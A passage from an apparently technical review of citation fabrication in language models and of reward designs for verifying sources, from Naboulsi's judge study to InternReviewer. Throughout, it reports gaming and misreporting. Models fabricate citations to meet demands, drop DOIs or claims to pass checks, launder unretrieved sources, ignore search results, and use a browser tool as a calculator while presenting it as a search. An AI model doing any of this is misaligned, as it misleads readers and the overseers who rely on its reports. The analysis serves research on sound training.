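All of these rates depend on the judge, and Naboulsi alone labeled the citations used to test it. In the first test, the judge agreed with 96 percent of his 50 labels. But 88 percent of those citations were real, so calling every citation real would have scored nearly as well. On a harder sample of 150, the judge's weighted accuracy was 72 percent, compared with 55 percent for calling every citation real. It flagged 78 percent of the fabricated citations, and 78 percent of the citations it flagged were fabricated.

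The database program also made mistakes. Naboulsi checked 20 citations it had confirmed as real and found that eight were fabricated. He then had the judge review 6,852 citations the program had confirmed, and it rejected 27 percent as fabricated. The figures above include this correction. Without it, the interaction for the original twelve checkpoints is 33.5 points instead of 47.8.

The judge's standard also drifted during the run. It labeled 37 percent of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, 49 percent of the next 7,500, and 50 percent of the rest, although the mix of citations barely changed. It searched less during the middle 7,500. Its searching then recovered, but its verdicts did not return to their earlier pattern, and the cause is unknown.

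Drift distorts a comparison only if it affects one side more than the other. Naboulsi found no sign that it affected the training stages differently (p = 0.83), and only weak signs that it affected the prompts differently (p = 0.12). Another test, based on how much the judge had searched, found a difference, but only for the prompt that allowed uncertainty. When he had 500 citations judged again, about one verdict in six changed, with no detectable difference between prompts, though the groups were small. The absolute rates are therefore uncertain, but drift is very unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points, and the gap is positive in all three fields.

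Naboulsi's answer to the question in his title is "possibly, but not proven", because he compared finished checkpoints and never changed a reward.

### An experiment that changed the reward

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did change it. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 sets of yes-or-no legal questions, using the reward

r = 1.0 × c + 0.7 × j + 0.3 × w,

where c is the number of citations, j the number of legal terms and w the number of words. Each is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at 3 in either direction. Neither the correct answer nor the existence of the cited cases affects the score.

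| Measure, on 320 test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a readable yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

In one example, the untrained model replied with only the correct answer, "yes". The trained model wrote 203 words about the contract clause, with no citations, no legal terms from the list and no answer.

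Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is optimal under such a reward. But the proof assumes that a model can write equally long and lawyerly text with or without a final answer. Both texts then earn the same reward, so the model has no incentive to add an answer or to leave it out. The proof shows only that abstaining earns more than policies that sometimes answer briefly.

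The token limit probably explains much of the collapse. Completions could have at most 256 tokens, and the prompt asked for the yes or no at the end. The reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, which wouldn't fit within the limit, so the model learned to write up to it. Average length rose from 136 tokens near the start to about 250 in the second half of training, which would have cut off many final answers. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish these cut-offs from a learned reluctance to answer, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would help. Too few answers remained to show whether the model kept its legal ability. On the main test, 66 percent of about 35 answers were correct, but on a smaller test only one of five was.

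The experiment didn't measure fabrication, because nobody looked up the cases in a database. On the smaller test of 84 questions, a program extracted 12 case names after training, up from two before. It accepted a case if each party's name had at least three characters, and all 12 passed. Some seem suspicious, such as *Bowers v. Hardy*, which resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Others are probably real cases whose names the program shortened, such as *States v. Scott* for *United States v. Scott*.

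In the abstract on the conference website, Sahoo and Shenk state that 89.3 percent of the citations after training were structurally implausible hallucinations. The figure appears to come from a misreading of their plausibility score, which averaged 0.107 and is 0 for any answer without a readable citation. If nine of the 84 answers had readable citations, all of which passed, the average would be 9/84, or 0.107. The other 89.3 percent would then be answers with no readable citation. In the full paper, they warn against reading the score as a hallucination rate.

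Citing increased in the run with this reward. Citations per word rose about sixfold, so the longer answers don't account for the whole increase. But the run used only one model, one random seed and one set of weights. Without a run that leaves out the citation term, it's unclear how much of the increase that term caused, since text with more legal wording might contain more case names anyway.

### A demand for citations that the sources can't meet

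Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni tested literal compliance more directly. Their *Paper Pilot* (2026) introduces a system that guides a language model in drafting scientific papers under human approval. They gave a model four real papers, which covered only four of six subtopics, and told it to write a literature review with at least one citation for each of the six.

Ordinary instructions allowed the model to cite the four papers and any other literature it knew. Paper Pilot's rules allowed it to cite only the four papers, prohibited it from inventing anything, and required it to mark unsupported subtopics with a placeholder describing the missing evidence. A program checked each citation's arXiv number, author and year against the arXiv database.

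| Model and instructions | Fabricated citations | Unsupported subtopics marked as gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, ordinary | 34 of 135 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2, Paper Pilot rules | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o mini, Paper Pilot rules | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |

GPT-4o mini invented no references under ordinary instructions because it ignored the citation requirement and covered the unsupported subtopics without citing anything. GPT-5.2 met the requirement and fabricated a quarter of its citations. Jha and colleagues conclude that the more capable model fabricates more because it tries harder to meet the requirement. Two models are too few to support a claim about capability, but the difference between them fits well with the idea that models fabricate citations in order to comply.

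Of the 34 fabricated citations, 27 had a real arXiv number that belonged to a different paper from the one the author and year implied. The required format had no title, so some of these may be real papers cited under the wrong number, which misdirects readers but is not the same as inventing a paper.

The test doesn't isolate the effect of letting a model mark a gap. A model that obeys a rule to cite only four supplied papers, with correct details for each, will fabricate almost nothing, whether or not it can use placeholders. Naboulsi's uncertainty prompt comes closer, because it adds only permission to admit doubt and a warning against guessing. Across his twelve checkpoints, it cut fabrication from 55 to 14 percent on unanswerable questions and from 29 to 8 percent on obscure ones. However, he didn't test it alongside a demand for citations.

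Jha and colleagues also tested what happens when that demand returns. After the model had marked the gaps, the user replied that the editor would not accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o mini gave way on 26 of 36 unsupported subtopics, mostly by citing real papers outside the permitted set, and fabricated four citations. GPT-5.2 had invented references when first asked for full coverage, but with an explicit rule against doing so, it gave way on only two of 24 subtopics and fabricated no citations.

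### What each design shows about cause

Experiments that change only the prompt can show what effect the prompt has. In Naboulsi's post-trained models, asking for citations increased fabrication more than asking for length did. Paper Pilot shows that a set of rules can stop fabrication in GPT-5.2, but not which rule is responsible. Neither result shows what made the models respond to requests this way.

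Naboulsi's comparison of stages comes closer to measuring the effect of training, because the models in each family start from the same base model. Post-training as a whole made fabricated citations more common, mostly because the models cited more often. But post-training combines example answers, preferences and rewards, and the largest increase came before the preferences and rewards were introduced. This is evidence that reward was not the main cause in these models, though it may still have added to the problem during DPO.

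Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, by contrast, changed the reward but did not check the references. Zhang and Stadie report fabrications with TEMPO's first reward but do not say how many. Post-trained models readily invent citations when a user merely asks for two, so it would be surprising if a reward for unchecked citations never had the same effect. But we still don't know how many of the extra citations in *Better Call Reward* were real.

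## Checks that a source exists, was retrieved and was used

Developers can check each source before counting it toward the reward, so that invented references aren't rewarded as much as real ones. A program can test whether the source exists, whether the model retrieved it while answering, and whether the answer depends on it. Existence is the easiest to test, but a source that exists can still be useless to the reader.

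### A reward for references that exist

Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 student report for the Stanford course CS224R, trained a model to cite real publications. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is small and open-weight. It answered medical questions from memory and listed its references, and a program searched for each one in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two databases of scholarly work. The reward was

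R = (V − 2F) / N − 0.1u,

where N is the number of references, V the number that passed the check, F the number that failed, and u the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references got −1.

Goyal trained the model with GRPO on 1,479 questions about Covid-19, using four completions per question. Goyal then tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each.

| Measure, on 160 test answers | Before training | Best checkpoint |
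|---|---|---|
| References that failed the check | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Answers in which every reference failed | 39% | 28% |
| References per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| References with a DOI | 54% | 14% |
| Average reward | −1.56 | −1.31 |

The reward rose on 30 of the 40 questions, so the improvement is probably more than sampling noise. But Goyal used only one random seed and picked the best checkpoint by its score on the same 40 questions, which inflates the result. By the end of training, the failure rate had risen back to 79.7 percent. An untrained 70-billion-parameter model from the same family had a lower failure rate than the trained one, at 68.5 percent.

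The model could easily have learned from this reward to stop citing. Without the small term for uncited sentences, the reward equals 3p − 2, where p is the share of references that pass. An answer with no references gets −1, and the reward falls below that when p is under one third. A model whose references fail three times out of four would therefore score higher by citing nothing. Goyal chose the −1 to discourage this, but the penalty is too small for a model this inaccurate. Because the reward is an average, it also favors one safe reference over eight of which some fail.

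Neither problem appeared, and the number of references hardly changed. Perhaps the untrained model so rarely wrote answers with few or no references that GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce.

### An audit that mostly looked for padding

Goyal audited the best checkpoint in six ways. Four were tests for padding and bookkeeping tricks: the same references reused across questions, duplicates within an answer, citation numbers that don't match the list, and sentences with four or more citations. None had become more common.

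A fifth test compared the answers that earned a positive reward. They averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 at the best checkpoint. Goyal concludes that the model no longer relied on citing few references to earn its reward. However, the test compares only three answers with four, because positive rewards went to 1.9 percent of the 160 answers before training and 2.5 percent after.

In the last test, the gain came from fewer answers in which everything failed, rather than from better scores for answers that were already good. Goyal takes this as a sign of genuine improvement. But the worst answers would also have improved first if the model had learned to leave out a detail that often caused failures.

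### Fewer DOIs: care, vagueness or both

The largest change in the table is in one such detail, the DOI, a permanent identifier that leads straight to a publication. According to Goyal, the program looks up a reference's DOI first and gives a failing score if it belongs to a paper with a different title. If there is no DOI, it searches by title and author instead. A reference to a real paper that fails because its DOI is wrong can therefore pass if the DOI is left out.

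This rule might account for the whole gain. The untrained model's 160 answers contained about 1,160 references, about 625 of them with a DOI. Raising the pass rate from 14.5 to 23.3 percent would take about 100 more passes. If one in six of the references with a DOI named a real paper and got only the DOI wrong, deleting the DOIs would add that many passes, even if the model recalled no additional papers. At least one of the untrained model's references looks like such a case. It lists a 2011 paper on gluten with Biesiekierski as first author and failed for a mismatched DOI, but it closely resembles a well-known real paper. Goyal could easily settle the question by removing the DOIs from the original answers and rerunning the check.

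Goyal describes the change as citing "more carefully", which is partly right, because a model that doesn't remember a DOI should leave it out rather than send the reader to the wrong paper. But a DOI is also the quickest way for a reader to check a reference, and the reward gave the model a reason to omit any DOI it was unsure of. The clinical model could similarly write "sodium" instead of "low sodium". If the references were being written more carefully, the 14 percent that kept a DOI should now have the right one more often. The report doesn't give this figure, so the change probably reflects both more care and the incentive to omit DOIs.

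The check is lenient about other details too. A candidate's title must be more than 70 percent similar to the one cited, and its total score must reach 70 points. If the titles are 75 percent similar, the year is right and the authors are entirely wrong, the reference still passes, with 50 points for the title and 40 for the year. Goyal reports that the program accepted no fabricated references on a test set of 47. But 35 of the 47 passed, so at most 12 were fabricated, and no errors in 12 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 22 percent.

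Even a correctly identified paper may have little to do with the question. The trained model cited famous sources more often, and mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. On a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward fell more on this question than on any other, so the trained model's references also did worse on existence, although Goyal presents the case as existence improving at the cost of relevance. Nobody scored relevance across the other 39 questions.

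### Real sources that the model never retrieved

When a model runs its own searches, a program can compare its citations with the log of what the searches returned. This catches citations to real sources that the model never retrieved, which an existence check would pass. But a reward can include this comparison and still give it too little weight.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, tested this before any training took place. They took logged answers by Qwen3-8B to questions that require facts from several passages, and edited each answer in one of three ways:

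- They deleted all the searches but kept the answer and its citations.
- They replaced a citation with an identifier that does not exist.
- They replaced a citation with a real passage from the collection that the model had not retrieved, which they call citation laundering.

An edit succeeded if the edited answer scored at least as high as the original. When the reward counted only correct answers, every edit succeeded because citations did not affect the score.

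Their base reward was more complicated. It gave up to 1.15 points for answer quality and up to 1.05 for grounding in evidence, among other terms, and subtracted 0.55 times the share of seven warning flags that an answer triggered. One flag was for unretrieved citations, so including one already lowered the reward by 0.55/7, or about 0.08. The next table shows how often the edits succeeded on 593 questions whose original answers had none of these faults.

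| Reward | Searches deleted | Nonexistent source | Unretrieved source, most similar passage | Unretrieved source, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0 | 0 | 4.30% | 6.66% |
| Base, minus 1.2 for an unretrieved citation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, minus a larger bundle of penalties | 0 | 0 | 1.69% | 3.37% |

The 4.30 percent figure is for replacing a passage with the one that shared the most words with the question and answer. The 6.66 percent figure is from a test in which Liu and colleagues tried up to eight similar passages and kept whichever scored highest. The figure rose to 13.74 percent when they used a standard search method and 16 candidates. It ranged from 10.6 to 19.6 percent in logged answers from four models, so the weakness isn't limited to one model.

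Even after a penalty of 0.08, swapping the citation raised the base reward by as much as 0.81. With a further penalty of 0.3 for any unretrieved citation, 4.0 percent of edits still succeeded, and with 0.6, 3.2 percent did. No edit succeeded with a further penalty of 1.2, because that exceeds every gain Liu and colleagues observed.

Even with no successes on 593 questions, the true success rate could be above zero. Liu and colleagues report an upper bound of about 0.50 percent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − 0.005)⁵⁹³, or about 5 percent. The bound applies only to the kinds of edits they tried.

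### How one penalty cancels another

Some edits succeeded again under the larger bundle, even though it included the same 1.2 penalty. Liu and colleagues attribute this to another penalty in the bundle, which subtracts 0.8 if a cited passage isn't among those that the benchmark's annotators marked as supporting the correct answer.

In one logged case, the original citation was not on the annotators' list, but the edited one was not flagged for this. The table tracks the edited answer's advantage over the original.

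| Step | Edited answer's reward minus the original's |
|---|---|
| Base reward | +0.81375 |
| Subtract 1.2 from the edited answer for an unretrieved citation | −0.38625 |
| Subtract 0.8 from the original for a citation not on the list | +0.41375 |

The two penalties lower the scores of different answers, so together they change the difference between those scores by only 0.4, which is less than the edit gained under the base reward. An added penalty is guaranteed not to help an edit only if the edit never removes a fault that it penalizes. Among answers whose original citation already incurred the 0.8 penalty, 13.92 percent of edits succeeded under the bundle, compared with 0.22 percent among the rest.

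The bundle also penalized about a quarter of the 593 original answers that followed every retrieval rule, mainly because it treated the annotators' lists of supporting passages as complete, though other passages may support an answer equally well.

The edited answer in this case may not be worse for the reader. Its new citation presumably leads to a passage that the annotators considered good support, so someone who followed it might find what they needed. But the model never read that passage. A reward that favors the swap therefore gives credit for a lucky guess, and using it in training would encourage the model to guess.

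### A penalty that almost never fired

Liu and colleagues then trained two models from the same checkpoint, with the same seed and questions. One run used the base reward and the other added the 1.2 penalty. They tested both models on 256 questions from each of three benchmarks.

Averaged over the benchmarks, citation precision was 2.02 percentage points higher with the penalty (95 percent interval 0.46 to 3.56), and the model retrieved or cited slightly more of the annotated support. Accuracy was 1.43 points higher, but its interval included zero. The model without the penalty made no unretrieved citations in 3,840 test answers, and the model with it made seven in the same number of answers, too few to conclude that the penalty made them more common.

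The penalty had little opportunity to affect training. It applied to 18 of 58,368 training completions, or 0.03 percent. These came from seven of the 7,296 GRPO groups, and the penalty changed the advantages in five of those groups.

(For the other two groups, Liu and colleagues point out that a penalty shared by a whole group disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. This can't be the full explanation, because two complete groups of eight would account for 16 of the 18 completions and leave two for the remaining five groups. Dividing by the standard deviation can also erase a penalty, for instance when seven completions tie and the penalized one was already below them.)

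Five groups seem too few to explain a two-point gain in precision. Small differences between training runs can compound, and the reported intervals reflect the choice of test questions rather than variation between runs. With only one run per reward, the gain may well be due to chance.

The editing program had access to the entire collection, whereas the model saw only what its searches returned, so the edits could probably succeed more often than the model would attempt them. On the open web, a model might remember the title and address of a famous paper and cite it without opening it. Liu and colleagues tested only closed collections with fixed identifiers, so their 0.03 percent figure is weak evidence of how often that happens.

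### Searches that do no searching

A model can call a search tool without looking for evidence, so a log of its tool calls doesn't prove that it searched. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI deployed in late 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and classifies it as reward hacking, which implies that training had rewarded tool use that only looked like research. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior OpenAI tracked across four deployments.

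Later models still showed this behavior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4, as judged by another model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

A model can also run a proper search and then ignore the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call it tool-call hacking when a model earns high rewards for well-formed tool calls and correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. In one demonstration, they replaced the text of a search result with the word "content". An existing research agent carried on as if it had found relevant information. Their own model, trained to assess its evidence, noted that the search had returned nothing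 relevant and tried another tool. They describe this difference as consistent but give only this example and no rates.

### Swapping the evidence during training

Ma and colleagues turned this kind of intervention into a reward. After each search, their model must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the relevant snippets by identifier. A program first checks that the cited identifiers appear in the results, which is the retrieval check again. It then tests one step per answer by altering the evidence:

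1. If the model said "yes", the program replaces the cited snippets with text on an unrelated topic. The reward is the resulting fall in the probability of "yes".
2. If the model said "no", the program replaces one result with a passage, written by another model, that looks relevant to the question. The reward is the resulting rise in the probability of "yes".

For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the cited snippets are removed, the step's reward is 0.6. If the model is equally likely to say "yes" without them, the reward is zero.

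Their trained model answered more questions correctly than a comparable agent that had the same tools but was rewarded only for format and correct answers. A judge model accepted 78.0 percent of the trained model's answers on one benchmark, compared with 67.4 percent of the other agent's, and 67.2 percent compared with 61.7 percent on another. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the swaps, because the model also learned from example answers by GPT-5 and was rewarded when a judge found that the cited evidence supported its answer. A run that tested two steps per answer trained more steadily and finished higher than one that tested a single step, which is more direct evidence.

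The swap, however, tests the model's verdict on the evidence. A model could learn to output "yes" for text on the right topic and "no" for everything else, and still answer from memory. The invented passages make this more likely, because they only need to look relevant and can be false, and the reward rises when the model rates them as more helpful. Shin and Kim's masking test on hospital records examined the prediction itself, and hiding the cited events affected it no more than hiding other events.

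The swap also rewards citing too much. Suppose a search returns five relevant snippets and the model cites one. After the swap, four relevant snippets remain, so "yes" is still a sensible verdict and the reward is close to zero. If the model cites all five, the swap removes every relevant snippet, so the probability of "yes" should fall sharply, and the reward includes no penalty for the four extra citations.

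### Removing the cited sentences

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, test the effect of the evidence on the answer's own words. Their model reads a long document and writes an answer in which each statement cites numbered sentences. For a statement r, let C be the whole document and E the cited sentences. They compute two quantities from the model's own probabilities:

- Necessity is log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E), the drop in the statement's log-probability when the cited sentences disappear.
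- Sufficiency is log p(r | E) − log p(r | C), which shows how well the statement holds up when only the cited sentences remain.

The reward is the sum of necessity and sufficiency, log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E). Suppose the statement has a log-probability of −10 given the whole document, −18 without the cited sentences and −11 with only those sentences. Necessity is then 8, sufficiency is −1, and the reward is 7. If the cited sentences were irrelevant, removing them would leave the log-probability at about −10, and keeping only them would make the statement much less likely, so the reward would be negative.

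Chuang and colleagues used this score to choose the best of ten candidate citations for each statement, then trained the model to prefer the chosen citations over its original ones. This raised the average F1 score for citations from 73.8 to 77.9. Choosing among ten candidates again after training raised it to 79.1. This stage required no human-labeled citations, although the starting model had learned from annotated examples. The accuracy of the answers did not change.

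The reward used by Chuang and colleagues also has no penalty for extra sentences. If the model cites the entire document, the sufficiency term is zero and removing the citation leaves the model with no evidence, so the reward will usually be high. They saw citations start to grow in this way. The best-scoring candidates were slightly longer than the originals, and after a model was trained on them, its average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens and its precision on one benchmark fell from 77.9 to 62.9 percent.

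To remedy this, they padded the shorter, rejected citations with random nearby sentences until both versions cited the same number, so that length no longer distinguished good citations from bad ones. Precision on that benchmark rose to 82.3 percent, though citations still grew to 105.7 tokens. But with four times as many training examples, citations reached 195.2 tokens and nearly all of the improvement in F1 on that benchmark disappeared.

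In these experiments, the statements stayed fixed while the model chose what to cite. Chuang and colleagues suggest moving on to methods that train on answers the model generates during training. If the same reward also shaped the statements, the model could raise its score by copying from a source or by choosing details it couldn't have known without the document. Removing a source makes a sentence copied word for word from it far less likely, but barely changes the likelihood of a sound paraphrase of a well-known fact.

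### Reading a change, or the lack of one

If removing a source doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the source, already known the fact, or found it elsewhere in the document. Suppose two sentences give the same date and the model cites one. Removing that sentence changes little, so the citation earns almost no credit for necessity, even though it is correct and the model may have relied on it. Citing both sentences would earn more. Repeated information caused the same problem in the hospital records.

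A change in the answer is just as ambiguous. *Search-G1* (2026) points out that if the fact containing the answer is replaced, the model may give a new answer because it reasoned about the evidence, because it copied whatever the context contained, or because the change disrupted it. Deleting text shortens the prompt, which can affect a model regardless of the text's content. In *IG-Search* (2026), average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 43.0 percent with a reward that compared retrieved documents with random ones, and 40.3 percent with one that compared them with an empty space.

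Rewarding a model for sensitivity to its context does not teach it which parts deserve attention. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) compared rewards based on masking different parts of the context. Masking random stretches of text did not lead the model to rely selectively on supporting evidence. Masking only the supporting passages requires someone to label them first, which this kind of test was supposed to avoid.

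A source can also affect an answer without supporting it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removed one document at a time from a search agent's results, let the agent continue, and measured how much worse the search went. Across 23,322 removals, the damage was almost uncorrelated (−0.026) with how useful the document looked on its own. A page that only names a film's director may let the agent search for the director's birthplace, but it would be a poor citation for the birthplace. A reward for use would encourage citing that page, and only a separate check of whether it supports the claim would reject it.

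## Count targets and claim-by-claim credit in research agents

Research agents search the web or a collection of papers and then write a report with citations. Because a page can influence an answer without supporting it, developers often have a judge model compare each claim with the sources cited for it. The largest part of the reward usually comes from a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the question, such as "names the drug's two main side effects". A smaller part depends on the citations, and some developers add a count target or a limit on the number of sources.

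### A three-claim answer under DR Tulu's reward

In DR Tulu, the agent attaches to each cited claim the identifiers of one or more search results. A program splits the report into claims, and Shao and colleagues score them as follows:

- R is the share of distinct identifiers in the report that resolve, meaning that they belong to results the agent retrieved. Without any citations, R is 0.
- Each claim's recall, r, is 1 if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. An uncited claim gets 0 if the judge decides that it needs a citation and 1 otherwise.
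- Each claim's precision, p, is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if not. Uncited claims get 1.
- The claim's score is f = 2rp/(r + p), or 0 if r and p are both 0.

The citation reward is 0.6 times the average f plus 0.4 times R.

Suppose such an agent had answered the question about Patty Mills's next contract with three claims:

1. Mills averaged 10.8 points a game. The cited page gives that figure, so f = 1.
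2. He won championships in 2014 and 2016. The cited page lists only 2014, so r = 0.5, p = 1 and f = 0.67.
3. Similar guards were signing for about $6 million a year. This needs a citation and has none, so r = 0 and f = 0.

The average f is 0.56 and both identifiers resolve, so the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 = 0.73. The next table shows what happens if the agent changes one thing about this answer.

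| Change to the answer | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Find a source that supports claim 3 | 0.93 |
| Delete claim 3 | 0.90 |
| Delete claims 2 and 3 | 1.00 |
| Repeat claim 1 | 0.80 |
| Add a sentence that needs no citation | 0.80 |
| Reword claim 2 as "he has championship experience" | 0.80 |
| Give claim 3 an invented identifier | 0.60 |
| Give claim 3 the source of claim 1, which doesn't support it | 0.73 |

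Finding a source for claim 3 would help the reader most, but deleting the claim earns almost as much reward and takes no searching. Deleting both imperfect claims earns the maximum reward. The formula averages over the claims the agent chose to make, so it favors short answers for the same reason that an average pass rate does.

Repetition and filler raise the score by lowering the share of bad claims, as repeated findings did in the clinical model. Changing claim 2 to the vaguer "he won a championship in 2014" would also raise the score to 0.80, the same score as correcting the claim would.

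The formula penalizes invented identifiers, assuming the judge finds no support when there is no text to read. It does much less to discourage citing real sources for claims they don't support. An uncited claim that needs support already scores zero, so attaching an irrelevant source that the agent has retrieved can't lower the reward, and it raises the reward whenever the judge mistakenly finds support. The judge also reads all of a claim's sources together, so citing five results for a claim that needs one doesn't lower the reward, provided that all five resolve and the extra text doesn't confuse the judge.

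### Training with and without the citation reward

Despite these incentives, DR Tulu's reports did not shrink to a few safe claims. On a benchmark of 100 questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 percent during reinforcement learning, and citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6 percent. The score for covering the benchmark's own criteria also rose, from 81.4 to 92.4, and the final reports averaged 35.8 citations. Shao and colleagues don't report the average number of citations before training, so it may have risen or fallen.

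The rubric probably prevented the collapse, because deleting a claim that a criterion requires lowers the rubric score. A language model writes the criteria after reading search results for the question. During training, it also compares the agent's answers and adds criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. Some of these are negative criteria, which lower the score of answers with a common fault.

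The citation reward also encourages copying, because a claim copied word for word from a source is certain to be supported by it. Shao and colleagues say that negative criteria can identify and suppress copying, but they demonstrate the method on a different fault. When they trained a model on a single question, some of its answers to a request for a survey paper contained Python code. The code became less common after new criteria penalized it.

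They also tested the citation reward by continuing training from a checkpoint at step 650 to step 1,300, once with the reward and once without it. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. Citation quality had already stopped improving by step 650, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agent needed the reward to reach that quality.

The main run suggests that the citation reward may also be needed later in training. Shao and colleagues switched it off after step 650 because the judge calls slowed training, then switched it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation quality had dropped. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for two checkpoints from the period without the reward. Between step 1,000 and step 1,900, precision fell from 90.6 to 88.6 percent and recall fell from 76.1 to 73.7 percent. By the end of training,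 precision was back at 90.5 percent, but recall was lower than at either checkpoint. These differences are small for 100 questions, and no parallel run kept the reward on throughout.

### Six distinct citations, spread through the text

Zhu and colleagues kept DR Tulu's claim-by-claim score in their own agent, DeepRubric, but changed the other part of the citation reward. Instead of R, they use

Q × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n).

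Q is the share of identifiers that resolve, multiplied by the share of cited claims that are at least four words (or similar units) and 18 characters long. The count score n is the number of distinct valid citations divided by six, capped at 1. The spread score d, also between 0 and 1, is higher when citations cover much of the text, are evenly spaced and have an average position near the middle.

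The minimum length stops the agent from attaching citations to single words or symbols. The count target discourages reports with few sources, and because it counts distinct identifiers, citing one result six times scores no higher than citing it once. The spread score discourages the agent from putting all its citations in one paragraph.

None of the three does much to discourage vague claims. "Solar power is growing" has four words and 22 characters, and nearly any article on the subject would support it. The spread score could even encourage the agent to place a citation where the text doesn't need one.

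The count target is also too weak to stop the agent from dropping claims. In the Mills example, suppose the agent has already deleted claim 3. Deleting claim 2 as well raises the average f from 0.83 to 1, which adds 0.10 to the citation reward. It also leaves the report with one distinct citation instead of two, which lowers the reward by 0.4 × 0.2 × 1/6, or about 0.013. Even if the spread score fell from 1 to 0, the reward would drop by only another 0.04.

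The total reward gives the rubric a weight of 0.5 and citations a weight of 0.2, with the rest going to format and searching. Going from no valid citations to six adds at most 0.016 through the count score. The average rubric has seven criteria, each scored from 0 to 4, so if they have equal weights, one more point on a single criterion adds 0.018. The count target can matter when GRPO compares otherwise nearly tied reports, but the rubric has far more influence over what a report contains.

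This protects the claims that the rubric covers. Deleting claim 3 would add about 0.033 to the total reward through the citation score, but if the claim fully satisfied one of seven criteria, deleting it would also subtract about 0.071. If no criterion covered the claim, the agent would get a higher reward by leaving it out, even if it were true and useful.

Zhu and colleagues put most of their effort into the rubrics. A language model breaks a topic into smaller questions, retrieves passages for each, and only then writes the training question and its criteria, both from those passages. The judge can therefore check factual criteria against the passages they came from.

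They tested whether this helps the judge notice false statements. For each of 750 reports, they made a copy with three to five facts changed, such as names or dates. Counting ties as half, the judge scored the original higher in 93.9 percent of pairs when the criteria were written from the evidence, and in 86.8 percent when they were written after a search on the finished question. This is encouraging, but each altered report contained several errors, and an average rubric has only about four factual criteria, so it will miss a single invented detail that no criterion mentions.

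### Limits on both sides in InternReviewer

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, train one agent to review scientific papers and another to write the authors' replies. Both search an index of about 593,000 computer science papers. Their reward for citations has stricter rules than DeepRubric's:

- The agent gets 1 point if the citations in the text exactly match its reference list, and loses 1 point otherwise.
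- Duplicate references cost 0.6, and numbering out of order costs 0.3.
- A further penalty applies if the text contains more than 3.5 citations per source.
- The number of references should typically be between two and five.
- If any reference doesn't match the title and arXiv number of a paper in the search log, the agent loses 1 point, however many other references are sound.

The first rule requires every listed reference to appear in the text. Like TEMPO's coverage gate, it is as easy to satisfy with two references as with five. The limit of 3.5 citations per reference targets what Su and colleagues call citation stuffing. A review with two references can cite them seven times in total before the penalty applies.

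The last rule gives the agent a reason to stay near the lower limit. Suppose each reference independently has a 95 percent chance of matching the log, and a review earns 1 point if all its references match and loses 1 point otherwise. The expected score is 0.81 with two references and 0.55 with five. The citation reward gives nothing extra for the additional references, so a careful but imperfect agent should cite two papers. The main results don't include the number of references per review, which would show whether this happened.

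Unretrieved and invented references became much rarer. The average score on the last rule rose from −0.82 before training to 0.86 after it. If every review scores either 1 or −1, the share of reviews with at least one unmatched reference fell from about 91 to 7 percent. Su and colleagues call every unmatched reference a hallucination, but the check can't distinguish an invented paper from a real one that the model cited from memory without retrieving it. In their comparison, GPT-5.2 scored −0.46, which implies at least one unmatched reference in about 73 percent of its reviews, but many of those papers may exist.

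The rules don't test whether a paper supports the point it accompanies. A separate model rewards similarity to a human-written review, but Su and colleagues remove the reference list before scoring the review with it. An agent could therefore retrieve two loosely related papers, mention each in passing, and get full marks for citations. Human annotators preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human-written ones 85 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the untrained model and 90 percent for GPT-5.2. The large improvement in references evidently had little influence on which reviews they preferred.

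A model can learn to fit such a target closely, as one agent did when its reward counted the steps in its search process. The agent earned 1 point for taking four to six steps, which allows one or two rounds of searching, and lost points for anything else. After training, it averaged 1.0000 on test papers, so it stayed within the range every time, while the untrained model averaged 0.76. Some papers presumably need more checking than others, but the reward allows very little variation.

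### Credit for the facts a question requires

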